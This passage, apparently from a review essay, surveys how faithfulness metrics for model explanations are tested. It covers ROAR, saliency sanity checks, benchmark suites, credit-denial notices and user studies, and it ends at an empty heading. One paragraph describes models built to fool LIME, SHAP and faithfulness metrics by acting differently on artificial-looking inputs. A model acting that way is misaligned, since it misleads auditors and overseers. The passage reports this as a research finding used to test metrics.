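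Explanation methods disagree with one another for much the same reason. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022, and Manna and Sett point out that even faithful methods can disagree, because they calculate importance differently. In the toy model, A and B are the most important features by Shapley value, but C is the only important one by occlusion. A faithfulness metric that removes single features can't settle the matter impartially, because occlusion calculates importance the same way.

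### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

The toy model gives a sensible score for every combination of features, but a real model is trained only on realistic inputs, and removing features often produces inputs unlike any it was trained on. If a tester sets a loan applicant's number of accounts to zero but leaves the age of the oldest account at twelve years, the result is an applicant who cannot exist. The model will still return a score, but that score may be a poor guide to how the model scores real people. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem, because the altered inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

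In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that correctly classified 76.68% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

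This can also distort comparisons between explanation methods. Wang and Wang ran a version of the deletion test on Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces smooth heat maps, and found that removing random pixels lowered the model's score faster than removing the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random removal leaves isolated specks all over the image, which seem to confuse the model more than one solid hole does, so the result doesn't show that a random ranking explains the model better. To separate the effect of the speckled pattern from that of the pixels' location, Wang and Wang also removed random pixels from within the region Grad-CAM had highlighted. This lowered the score more than either of the other two removals, so both the pattern and the location contributed.

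Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the most important 10% of pixels in each image with an average colour, trains a new network on the damaged training images, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. She then repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The better the attributions, the faster accuracy should fall. Because the new network has seen damaged images in training, the damage alone should not confuse it.

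To check the idea, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carried information, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall almost at once, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the test had removed the 12 useless features. On real images, the three basic methods they tested did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the results for 15 noisy copies of each image did much better, but a third did worse than using a single copy.

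Retraining has other problems besides the computing time. It tests a new network instead of the one being explained, and the new network can learn to use features that the original ignored. If A and B carry the same information, as they nearly do in the toy model, then removing A leaves a retrained model just as accurate as before, even if the original relied entirely on A. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once all the redundant features have been removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also get clues from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a bird-shaped hole is good evidence that the original image contained a bird.

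Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. In the example their proof uses, each input is two coin flips, and the correct label is the first flip. One model relies on the first flip and another on the second, and an attribution marks the flip that each model relies on. A rule that always marks the first flip carries no information about either model, but it gets a better ROAR score than this attribution because it always removes the flip that determines the label. ROAR directly measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which overlaps with what a particular model uses but isn't the same.

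Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in images. On a dataset of birds, removing half of the pixels individually at random left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same total area left them with 28%. Neither procedure uses any information about the model. This suggested that blurring a heat map, which makes the removed pixels clump together, would improve its score. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it cannot add information about the model that the original heat map lacked. Another filter that merges nearby pixels improved the score in 74. Some of the differences were small, but their direction is hard to dispute. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, had the same weakness.

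This contrasts oddly with the results of Wang and Wang. Scattered pixels do more damage than solid regions without retraining, but less with it. A smooth heat map may therefore score poorly on one test and well on the other for reasons that have little to do with the model it explains.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by changing the model instead of the input. It tests saliency maps, which are heat maps of important pixels, in two ways. The parameter test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the heat maps before and after. The data test compares the heat maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them.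 A heat map that stays the same in either test cannot depend on what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their heat maps barely changed when the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. People find such outlines convincing because they trace the bird or dog in the picture, which is presumably why nobody had noticed the problem.

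Other methods were harder to judge because the result depended on how the tester compared the heat maps. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its heat map still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had become random. The old and new heat maps were still similar if the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, but their correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately if the comparison included the sign.

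Whether a method passes the parameter test may also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially designed tasks, such as classifying images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, and the paper found no reason in these tests to prefer either.

### Benchmark suites

Software packages now bundle many of these metrics. *OpenXAI* (2022) combines datasets, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards. Dembinsky and colleagues list 11 metrics for it, covering faithfulness and stability. Two of the faithfulness metrics measure how much the output changes when noise is added to certain features. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds noise to the highest-ranked features, so a larger change is better. PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) adds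 it to the unimportant ones, so a smaller change is better. These two metrics are closely related to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Most of the other faithfulness metrics compare an attribution with a known correct one, so they can't be used for a neural network.

Quantus is a larger toolkit, with 27 metrics by the same count. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups as faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. The randomisation group contains tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues. Robustness metrics test whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Localisation metrics test whether it highlights the expected part of the image, which makes them closer to measures of plausibility than of faithfulness.

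Having the metrics in one package makes it easy to run them all, but their results don't combine into a single grade. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation gets a perfect robustness score if it is the same for every input. A method could do well in several of the groups and still have nothing to do with the model. The practical danger is that an engineer with a deadline can pick a metric on which their preferred method comes first.

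### Testing the metrics

Because the metrics disagree, some researchers now evaluate the metrics themselves, which is called meta-evaluation. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a toolkit for identifying reliable metrics. Shanklin and colleagues summarise an earlier attempt by Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the field that studies how to measure traits such as intelligence. If several questionnaires measure the same trait, people's results on them should agree. Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics for saliency maps did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

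Disagreement of this kind doesn't show which metric is wrong, if any is. A more direct test uses a case where the right answer is known. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) did this with models that other researchers had built to fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, so a model can behave differently when an input looks artificial, and the explanation will describe the wrong behaviour. The paper tested whether PGI and PGU would rank genuine explanations above spurious ones. PGU failed in seven cases out of ten and PGI in three. Both metrics also change the input artificially, so a model that fools the explanation methods can fool the metrics too. In separate comparisons, both metrics ranked random explanations surprisingly high.

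The same paper proposes an alternative metric, AXE, which made no errors in these ten cases. That is encouraging, but ten cases are few, and a new metric would be expected to pass the test in the paper that introduces it. The models were also built to deceive. An ordinary credit model isn't designed to switch behaviour when an input looks odd, so the other metrics' error rates probably overstate the problem for most users. They are more relevant to an auditor who suspects that a company is hiding something.

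Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that many of the metrics correctly measure different things, and that the setting, such as a credit refusal, can give grounds for choosing among them. On this view, meta-evaluation can't identify a single correct metric, but it can still catch metrics that fail to measure what they are supposed to. The toy model partly supports this view, because its conflicts arise without any measurement error. But the effect of blurring on ROAR scores is hard to attribute to a different and equally legitimate idea of faithfulness.

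### What a failed test can rule out

Defenders of these tests reasonably reply that a test can be useful for rejecting explanations even if it can't identify the best one. Adebayo and colleagues write that "we can safely reject the method" if its output stays the same under a change to the model or data that the task requires it to respond to. For example, an engineer who wants to find out what a network has learned has no use for a heat map that looks the same when the network has learned nothing. Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still describe the model badly.

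The toy model gives some support to this reply. Reversing the signs of the Shapley values gives (−0.3, −0.3, −0.2), which implies that every feature lowered the score. The mean squared error is then 0.11 for single removals, 0.81 for pairs and 2.56 for removing all three, each larger than the corresponding error for both the Shapley values and occlusion. So the choice of removals here decides which of two defensible attributions ranks first, but the wrong one ranks below both in every case.

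Real tests are less clear-cut, because an explanation can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Grad-CAM did worse than random pixels in the deletion test, but discarding it on that evidence would have been a mistake. Guided Backpropagation failed one version of the randomisation test and passed another. A failure is a good reason to reject an explanation when the reader needs the property the explanation lacked and the test's altered inputs or models give a meaningful result. The original parameter test meets both conditions for an engineer debugging an image classifier of the kind Adebayo and colleagues used.

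Rejecting bad explanations still leaves the engineer with several that contradict one another. In the toy model, the Shapley values and occlusion both remain. One ranks A and B joint first, while the other gives A no importance. Testing the model further will not help the engineer choose between them, because the model's score for every possible input is already known.

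## Credit denial notices and the choices inside a metric

When two explanations contradict each other but both describe the model correctly, it may help to ask what the explanation is for. Credit denials in the United States are a good test of this idea, because federal law requires lenders to explain them and Congress recorded its reasons for the requirement.

### The duty to give principal reasons

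Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, and anyone it turns down is entitled to a statement of reasons. The Act requires those reasons to be specific, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, calls for the "principal reasons". America's Credit Unions, a trade association, explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender can't satisfy the regulation by citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The regulation's sample form is a checklist with entries such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". The letter giving the reasons, which lawyers call an adverse action notice, is a kind of rationale, since it names factors without attaching numbers to them.

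The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The lender need not say how the factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

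These rules in effect require faithful explanations, but they don't define what makes a reason principal. The CFPB says a lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either among all applicants or among those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Comparing scores this way suits a scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so there may be no separate points to compare.

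In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular saying that lenders who use complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as other lenders. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, on 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew that circular and another from 2023 on the sample forms. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, reported in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. Even if it is, the duty has not changed, because it comes from the Act, which the circulars only interpreted.

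A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 made three main changes to Regulation B, summarised in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. It removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a policy harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists the same three subjects, and none of them concerns notices. On 29 October two non-profit organisations sued to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the non-profits, says the suit contests those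 three changes, so the notice duty should survive whichever side wins.

Shanklin and colleagues recount that Congress had two purposes when it added the duty in 1976. Lenders who have to explain a denial should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who learn why they were denied can improve their applications or correct errors. The deterrent works mainly against deliberate discrimination, which remains illegal under the 2026 rule.

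### Three choices inside a faithfulness metric

Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to show how someone might justify choosing one faithfulness metric over another. They first rewrite eight existing metrics in a common form, which they call a faithfulness specification. It has three parts: the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original, the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results into one number. The table gives five of the eight in simplified form.

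| Metric | Inputs to compare with the original | Response that favours the explanation | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | None needed for one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | None needed for one comparison |
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | The score changes by the amount the attribution predicts | Average |
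| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | Larger falls go with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| PGU | Inputs with noise added to low-ranked features | The score hardly changes | Average |

Changing any one part of a metric can reverse a result. In the toy model, occlusion scored better than Shapley values on infidelity when the tester removed single features but worse when she removed pairs, although the favoured response and the averaging stayed the same. The form covers only tests that alter the input to a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains new models, and the randomisation tests, which scramble the model's weights.

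A developer who reports a comprehensiveness score has made all three choices, perhaps without realizing it. Shanklin and colleagues want developers to state these choices and explain why they suit the intended use.

### Why faithfulness leaves these choices open

Shanklin and colleagues' case depends on a view about why the metrics disagree. They argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that is incompletely specified, so anyone who wants to measure it has to fill in the details for a particular use. They also consider two other explanations. Faithfulness might be a contested concept, like fairness, with people holding rival ideas of what the word means. Or the metrics might be imperfect instruments for measuring the same quantity, like thermometers that give slightly different readings.

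Shanklin and colleagues argue against calling faithfulness a contested concept, since all eight metrics judge explanations by how the model's score responds to altered inputs. This agreement is weak evidence, because their form admits only metrics that use those scores. It excludes any metric that tests whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's "true reasoning process" suggests such a standard, and researchers who study a model's activations often have a similar one in mind. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and metric they examined, and within those limits it is reasonable.

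They argue that the metrics must differ in what they define, not just in how well they measure it, because each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original did. This doesn't quite follow, because an exact formula also relates a faulty thermometer's reading to the instrument's state, and we can write that formula down without learning whether the thermometer was supposed to measure temperature. The toy model is better evidence, because the metrics disagree there without any measurement error.

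Their most convincing argument, which doesn't depend on the rewriting, is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and attributions and rationales don't make clear which claim is meant. In the toy model, the Shapley value of 0.3 for feature A is correct as a measure of A's average contribution but wrong as a prediction of what removing A would do. Similarly, a notice that lists "length of residence" might mean that the lender would have approved the applicant if she had lived there longer, or only that the factor accounted for a large part of her shortfall.

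On this view, the setting fills the gap. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish explanatory grounds (what the explanation is supposed to explain, and in what form), institutional grounds (the rules about what it must disclose) and normative grounds (the purposes the disclosure serves). They then try these out on a bank's procedure for writing credit notices.

### The choice of reference applicant

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They developed it at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The lender's model predicts each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. To explain a refusal, the lender picks a reference profile below the cut-off and divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and the profile's among the applicant's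 features. The division uses baseline Shapley, a version of Shapley values that gives absent features the reference profile's values. Nair and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.

They tried the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, with a cut-off of 25%. The reference profile was set at the 75th percentile of each of ten features and had a 1.6% risk of default. The table shows how much each group of features contributes to the difference between this reference and each of two refused applicants.

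| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit utilisation | 0.5% | −0.3% |
| Overdue accounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |

Nair and colleagues conclude that the main reasons for the first refusal were the age of the applicant's credit history, which they call "much more important", and the number of inquiries. But she missed approval by only 0.22, with log-odds of −0.88 against a cut-off of about −1.10. The procedure divides up the difference between her log-odds and the reference's −4.12, which is 3.24. About 93% of that difference lies between the cut-off and the reference, so it has nothing to do with whether she qualified.

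The choice of comparison applicant can change the reasons a notice gives. Suppose a simpler model adds 0.3 to the log-odds for each recent inquiry and subtracts 0.2 for each year of credit history. An applicant has four years of history and three inquiries. Compared with an excellent customer who has 20 years of history and no inquiries, her history accounts for 3.2 of the difference and her inquiries for 0.9. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with six years and one inquiry, her history accounts for 0.4 and her inquiries for 0.6. Both calculations are exact, and the model has no interactions. Yet a notice that gave only one reason would cite her history in the first case and her inquiries in the second.

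Nair and colleagues say that any reference point will work mathematically. Lenders commonly choose values at or near the best in the approved range, though Nair and colleagues think a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the applicant would have qualified, which makes the explanation close to a counterfactual. A lender could also restrict the search for that point to features that applicants find easier to change. The nearest point would be most favourable to the applicant. However, it differs from person to person, which makes it harder for a lender to explain to customers, and it depends on the model's estimate of the approval boundary.

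Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the cut-off, and the three grounds support this choice. The explanatory ground is that a notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the standard for approval is the natural comparison. The institutional ground is that the CFPB's first example uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The normative ground is that a notice meant to teach applicants where they fell short should compare them with people who just qualified, because an applicant does not need to match an excellent customer.

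The institutional ground is the weakest of the three, because the CFPB's second example uses the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused. The regulation therefore permits a reference that has no particular connection with the cut-off. Still, the 75th percentile would be hard to defend on any of these grounds, except perhaps that it is simple and the same for everyone. Shanklin and colleagues say that the Wells Fargo procedure allows a better reference and that only the worked example falls short.

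A more recent proposal, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), uses real applicants from a band of passing scores as references and averages over them. This avoids a weakness of percentile profiles, which may contain a combination of values that no real person has. The paper acknowledges that its choice of references doesn't follow from the Shapley rule either.

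How features are grouped also affects the notice. For the riskier of the two applicants, Nair and colleagues first calculated a share for each feature separately. The two largest were the number of accounts overdue by 30 days or more (31.3%) and the total amount overdue (28.9%), so a two-reason notice would have named essentially the same problem twice. Grouping the overdue measures allows the notice to include the age of the credit history. It also raised the share for age from 26.5% to 30.2%, although age was in a group by itself. Grouping can also hide details. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large share for a block of revolving-credit features does not show whether the notice should mention high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

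### Factors that matter only together

The grounds give a less definite answer when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to her log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between history and utilisation, giving them 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

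Yet if she could correct only one problem, she should choose her history or her utilisation, because correcting either would remove the whole 4. Suppose a card company misreported her utilisation. Notices should help people find this kind of error, but this one gives her no reason to look for it.

To see what the procedure implicitly rewards, Shanklin and colleagues found a faithfulness metric that ranks notices of a given length in the same order. The tester replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and records how far the log-odds fall. A notice scores highly if the log-odds tend to fall further when the group includes more of the factors the notice names. The score is a weighted correlation. With four factors, each group of one or three counts twice as much as each group of two. The table shows each notice's score for the imaginary applicant and what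 she would gain by correcting both problems it names. Utilisation could replace history in the second and third rows without changing the numbers.

| Factors in the notice | Average Shapley value | Correlation | Fall in log-odds if she corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| History and delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| History and inquiries | 2.25 | 0.51 | 6.5 |
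| History and utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The notice that would help the applicant most lists delinquency with either history or utilisation. The notice with the highest correlation does not list such a pair. Ranking factors by what each would achieve alone would be even worse, since it would select history and utilisation, and after she had corrected one of these, correcting the other would gain her nothing.

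Shanklin and colleagues give another reason not to rank factors by their individual effects. Suppose a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, as the toy model does in reverse with A and B. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor has an individual effect of zero even though together they caused the penalty. Shapley values give each factor a share. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not recommend a replacement for the Shapley ranking, but they say that anyone who uses it should explain why dividing up responsibility matters more than pointing applicants to the most valuable corrections.

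The CFPB's comment about the number of reasons would allow the lender in this example to name all four factors. A real model may have many more than four, and then the lender has to leave some out.

The idea of a helpful correction also rests on assumptions. In *The hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and principal reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that such explanations assume a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. If the applicant's short credit history is recorded correctly, she can only wait. She may be able to lower her utilisation by paying off a card, but that might leave her without money for an overdue bill. They also question whether the distribution of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. A profile made of 75th percentiles relies on a similar scaling, since it treats the 75th percentile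 as an equally reasonable target for every feature, however hard it is for a person to reach.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021), which Shanklin and colleagues cite, describes the contestable values inside explanation methods. These values concern what makes an explanation good as knowledge, such as whether a single answer for everyone is better than one suited to a particular reader. Such a judgement can easily look like a mathematical fact. The equal split between history and utilisation follows from the Shapley axioms, but a lender still has to decide whether those axioms describe what an applicant should learn.

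### Choosing a flattering metric

If several metrics are legitimate, a lender could choose whichever makes its notices look best. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider situations where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have different interests. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the provider has enough freedom to get both, even without tampering with a particular explanation method, because there is no uniquely correct explanation to compare with.

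Baseline Shapley always gives a share of zero to a factor on which the applicant and the reference have the same value. Suppose a lender's model penalises addresses in a certain neighbourhood. If the lender compares each refused resident with an approved applicant from the same neighbourhood, the address will never appear among the reasons. A faithfulness metric that uses the same reference will not detect the omission, because none of its comparisons changes the address. The notice would break the rule against leaving out a principal reason, but the lender could show an examiner a correct calculation and a good score.

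Making the lender publish its specification and the reasons for it would probably help in a case as blatant as this one. The lender would have to defend matching people by neighbourhood, and the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination is a strong reason against doing so. The CFPB's examples also use averages over many applicants, which leaves less room for picking a convenient individual. These are the institutional and normative grounds that Shanklin and colleagues describe, and in this case they rule out at least one option.

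Subtler choices would be harder to police. A lender might use the average applicant as its baseline instead of the barely successful one, or group utilisation with balances, and could reasonably defend each decision. It could try several combinations, keep the one that produced the least embarrassing reasons, and write the justification afterwards. Publishing its choice would not reveal the combinations it rejected. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned more generally that the freedom to decide which features a notice highlights could give lenders unchecked power.

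A lender would find this harder to do if it fixed its specification before generating any notices and used the same reference for everyone. An auditor with access to the model could also recalculate a sample of notices under other defensible specifications and report how often the stated reasons changed. If they changed often, the lender would need a much better justification for its choice than convenience. The applicant can't make these checks, because the notice doesn't have to mention the method or the reference.

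### Defining the problem first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that explanation methods fail because nobody defined the problem they were supposed to solve. They say researchers should first state the problem formally, then design a method for it, and then test the method against a criterion of correctness that follows from the definition. Shanklin and colleagues instead start with existing metrics and ask what could justify using them.

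The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Haufe and colleagues expect different uses to need different definitions of correctness and so aren't looking for a single best metric either. Under their approach, a lender must define "principal reason" before choosing a method, and so has fewer chances to adjust the definition to suit the results. This order would also expose vague goals early, since anyone formalising the purpose of a credit notice would soon have to decide whether it should divide responsibility or point to the most valuable correction.

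Someone still has to make that decision after the problem is formalised. Everything in the four-factor example is already formal, including the model, the reference and the ranking rule, but the example lacks a judgement about what applicants are owed. A lender could write a precise definition that serves its own interests as easily as one that serves applicants.

The credit case also shows why the definition has to come from the use. Haufe and colleagues object that popular methods systematically give importance to features that are statistically independent of the outcome the model predicts. This is a serious fault if a bank wants to learn what makes people default, but the law may require a denial notice to include such features. If a model scores the age of an applicant's car and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if car age doesn't help predict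 repayment. A method that left out car age because it is unrelated to default would hide the model's flaw from the applicant, who is best placed to complain about it.

Neither Nair and colleagues nor Shanklin and colleagues tested their notices on applicants. The argument for naming utilisation depends on an applicant checking the figure, finding the mistake and getting it corrected. She might instead throw the letter away, or close a card, which could raise her utilisation.

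## Whether benchmark scores predict human benefit

If a faithfulness score is a good stand-in for usefulness, explanations that score better should help people more. Researchers have tested this by scoring a set of explanations, giving them to people doing a task, and correlating the scores with how well people did. Most of these studies found a weak correlation or none, though several could easily have missed a moderate one.

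### Heat maps and image classifiers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 members of the public an image, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half saw a wide range of ImageNet pictures and the rest saw dog breeds. Some participants also saw a heat map, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. The researchers took 150 correctly labelled images from each dataset and correlated people's accuracy on an image with three automatic scores for its heat map. For Grad-CAM on the ImageNet pictures, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the strongest accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations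 were between −0.12 and 0.07.

All three scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because they compare the heat map with a box that a person drew around the object. The correlations also came only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the right answer was always to accept the label, so they can't show whether better heat maps help people catch mistakes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a real faithfulness metric, the deletion test, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, in which participants learned to predict a classifier's output. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's output and a heat map, then predicted its output for seven new images without heat maps. The table shows their accuracy relative to that of people who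 trained without heat maps, so a number above 1 means the heat maps helped.

| Source of the heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| A program that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

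The husky classifier relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, and heat maps revealed this well. The leaves came from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. On the fox images, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped people predict its answers.

Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful. If anything, they were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Deletion scores did not explain the failure on foxes either. Colin and colleagues suspect that the problem there was with heat maps in general, which show which parts of an image affected the classifier's decision but not what it detected in them. Knowing that the ears affected the decision is little help if both species' ears look much the same.

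With only six methods, however, a correlation within one task would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The heat maps also differed in smoothness and complexity, and either difference could have hidden an effect of faithfulness. Other researchers got similar results with different designs. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reports that automatic metrics did not rank explanation methods clearly and did not reflect what mattered to people.

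### Shapley values and counterfactuals

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) removed the differences in appearance by giving every explanation the same display. It compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases from five datasets, including loan applications and card payments. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four most important features, with a short sentence about each. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

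The table gives the results for four of the eight versions. The last three columns are odds ratios, so a number above 1 is an improvement. The clarity column compares each version with the average explanation, while the confidence and accuracy columns compare it with no explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
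|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of model scores | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values drawn for each feature separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

Of the eight versions, the one that replaced absent features with zero had the best deletion score, and the one that used cases from a chosen score range had the best insertion score. People found these two the least clear. The version they found clearest had one of the two lowest insertion scores. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues repeated the comparison case by case, adjusting for case difficulty and participant experience, none of the automatic metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower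 confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

The version of the explanation that draws on similar cases raised people's confidence the most but did not make them more accurate. It can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Researchers call such an explanation "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". Increased confidence is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and in fraud review it could lead analysts to trust the model too much.

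Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also conclude that the metrics fail to predict how useful explanations are for decisions. The evidence for this is weaker, because their case-by-case analysis covered clarity and confidence but not accuracy. No version had a reliable effect on accuracy, so there was little for a metric to predict. The estimates were also imprecise. The odds ratio of 1.19 in the last row could plausibly be as low as 0.8 or as high as 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, a true value of 1.7 would mean they were right 87% of the time with them, an improvement that would matter to a bank.

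*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with ratings from 167 people. The metrics measured properties such as how many features the explanation changes and how closely the result resembles real data. Participants rated 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as whether they were plausible and detailed enough. The correlations between metrics and ratings were mostly weak and varied by dataset, and combining the metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

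Each dataset contributed only 25 or 30 explanations, enough for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric whose correlation with people's views is below 0.3 would be of little practical use. That is fair, but the study could still have missed a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5. The explanations may also have been too similar for a correlation to show. They all came from one method and correctly described a change that would alter the model's prediction, and their average ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale.

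### What a weak correlation can mean

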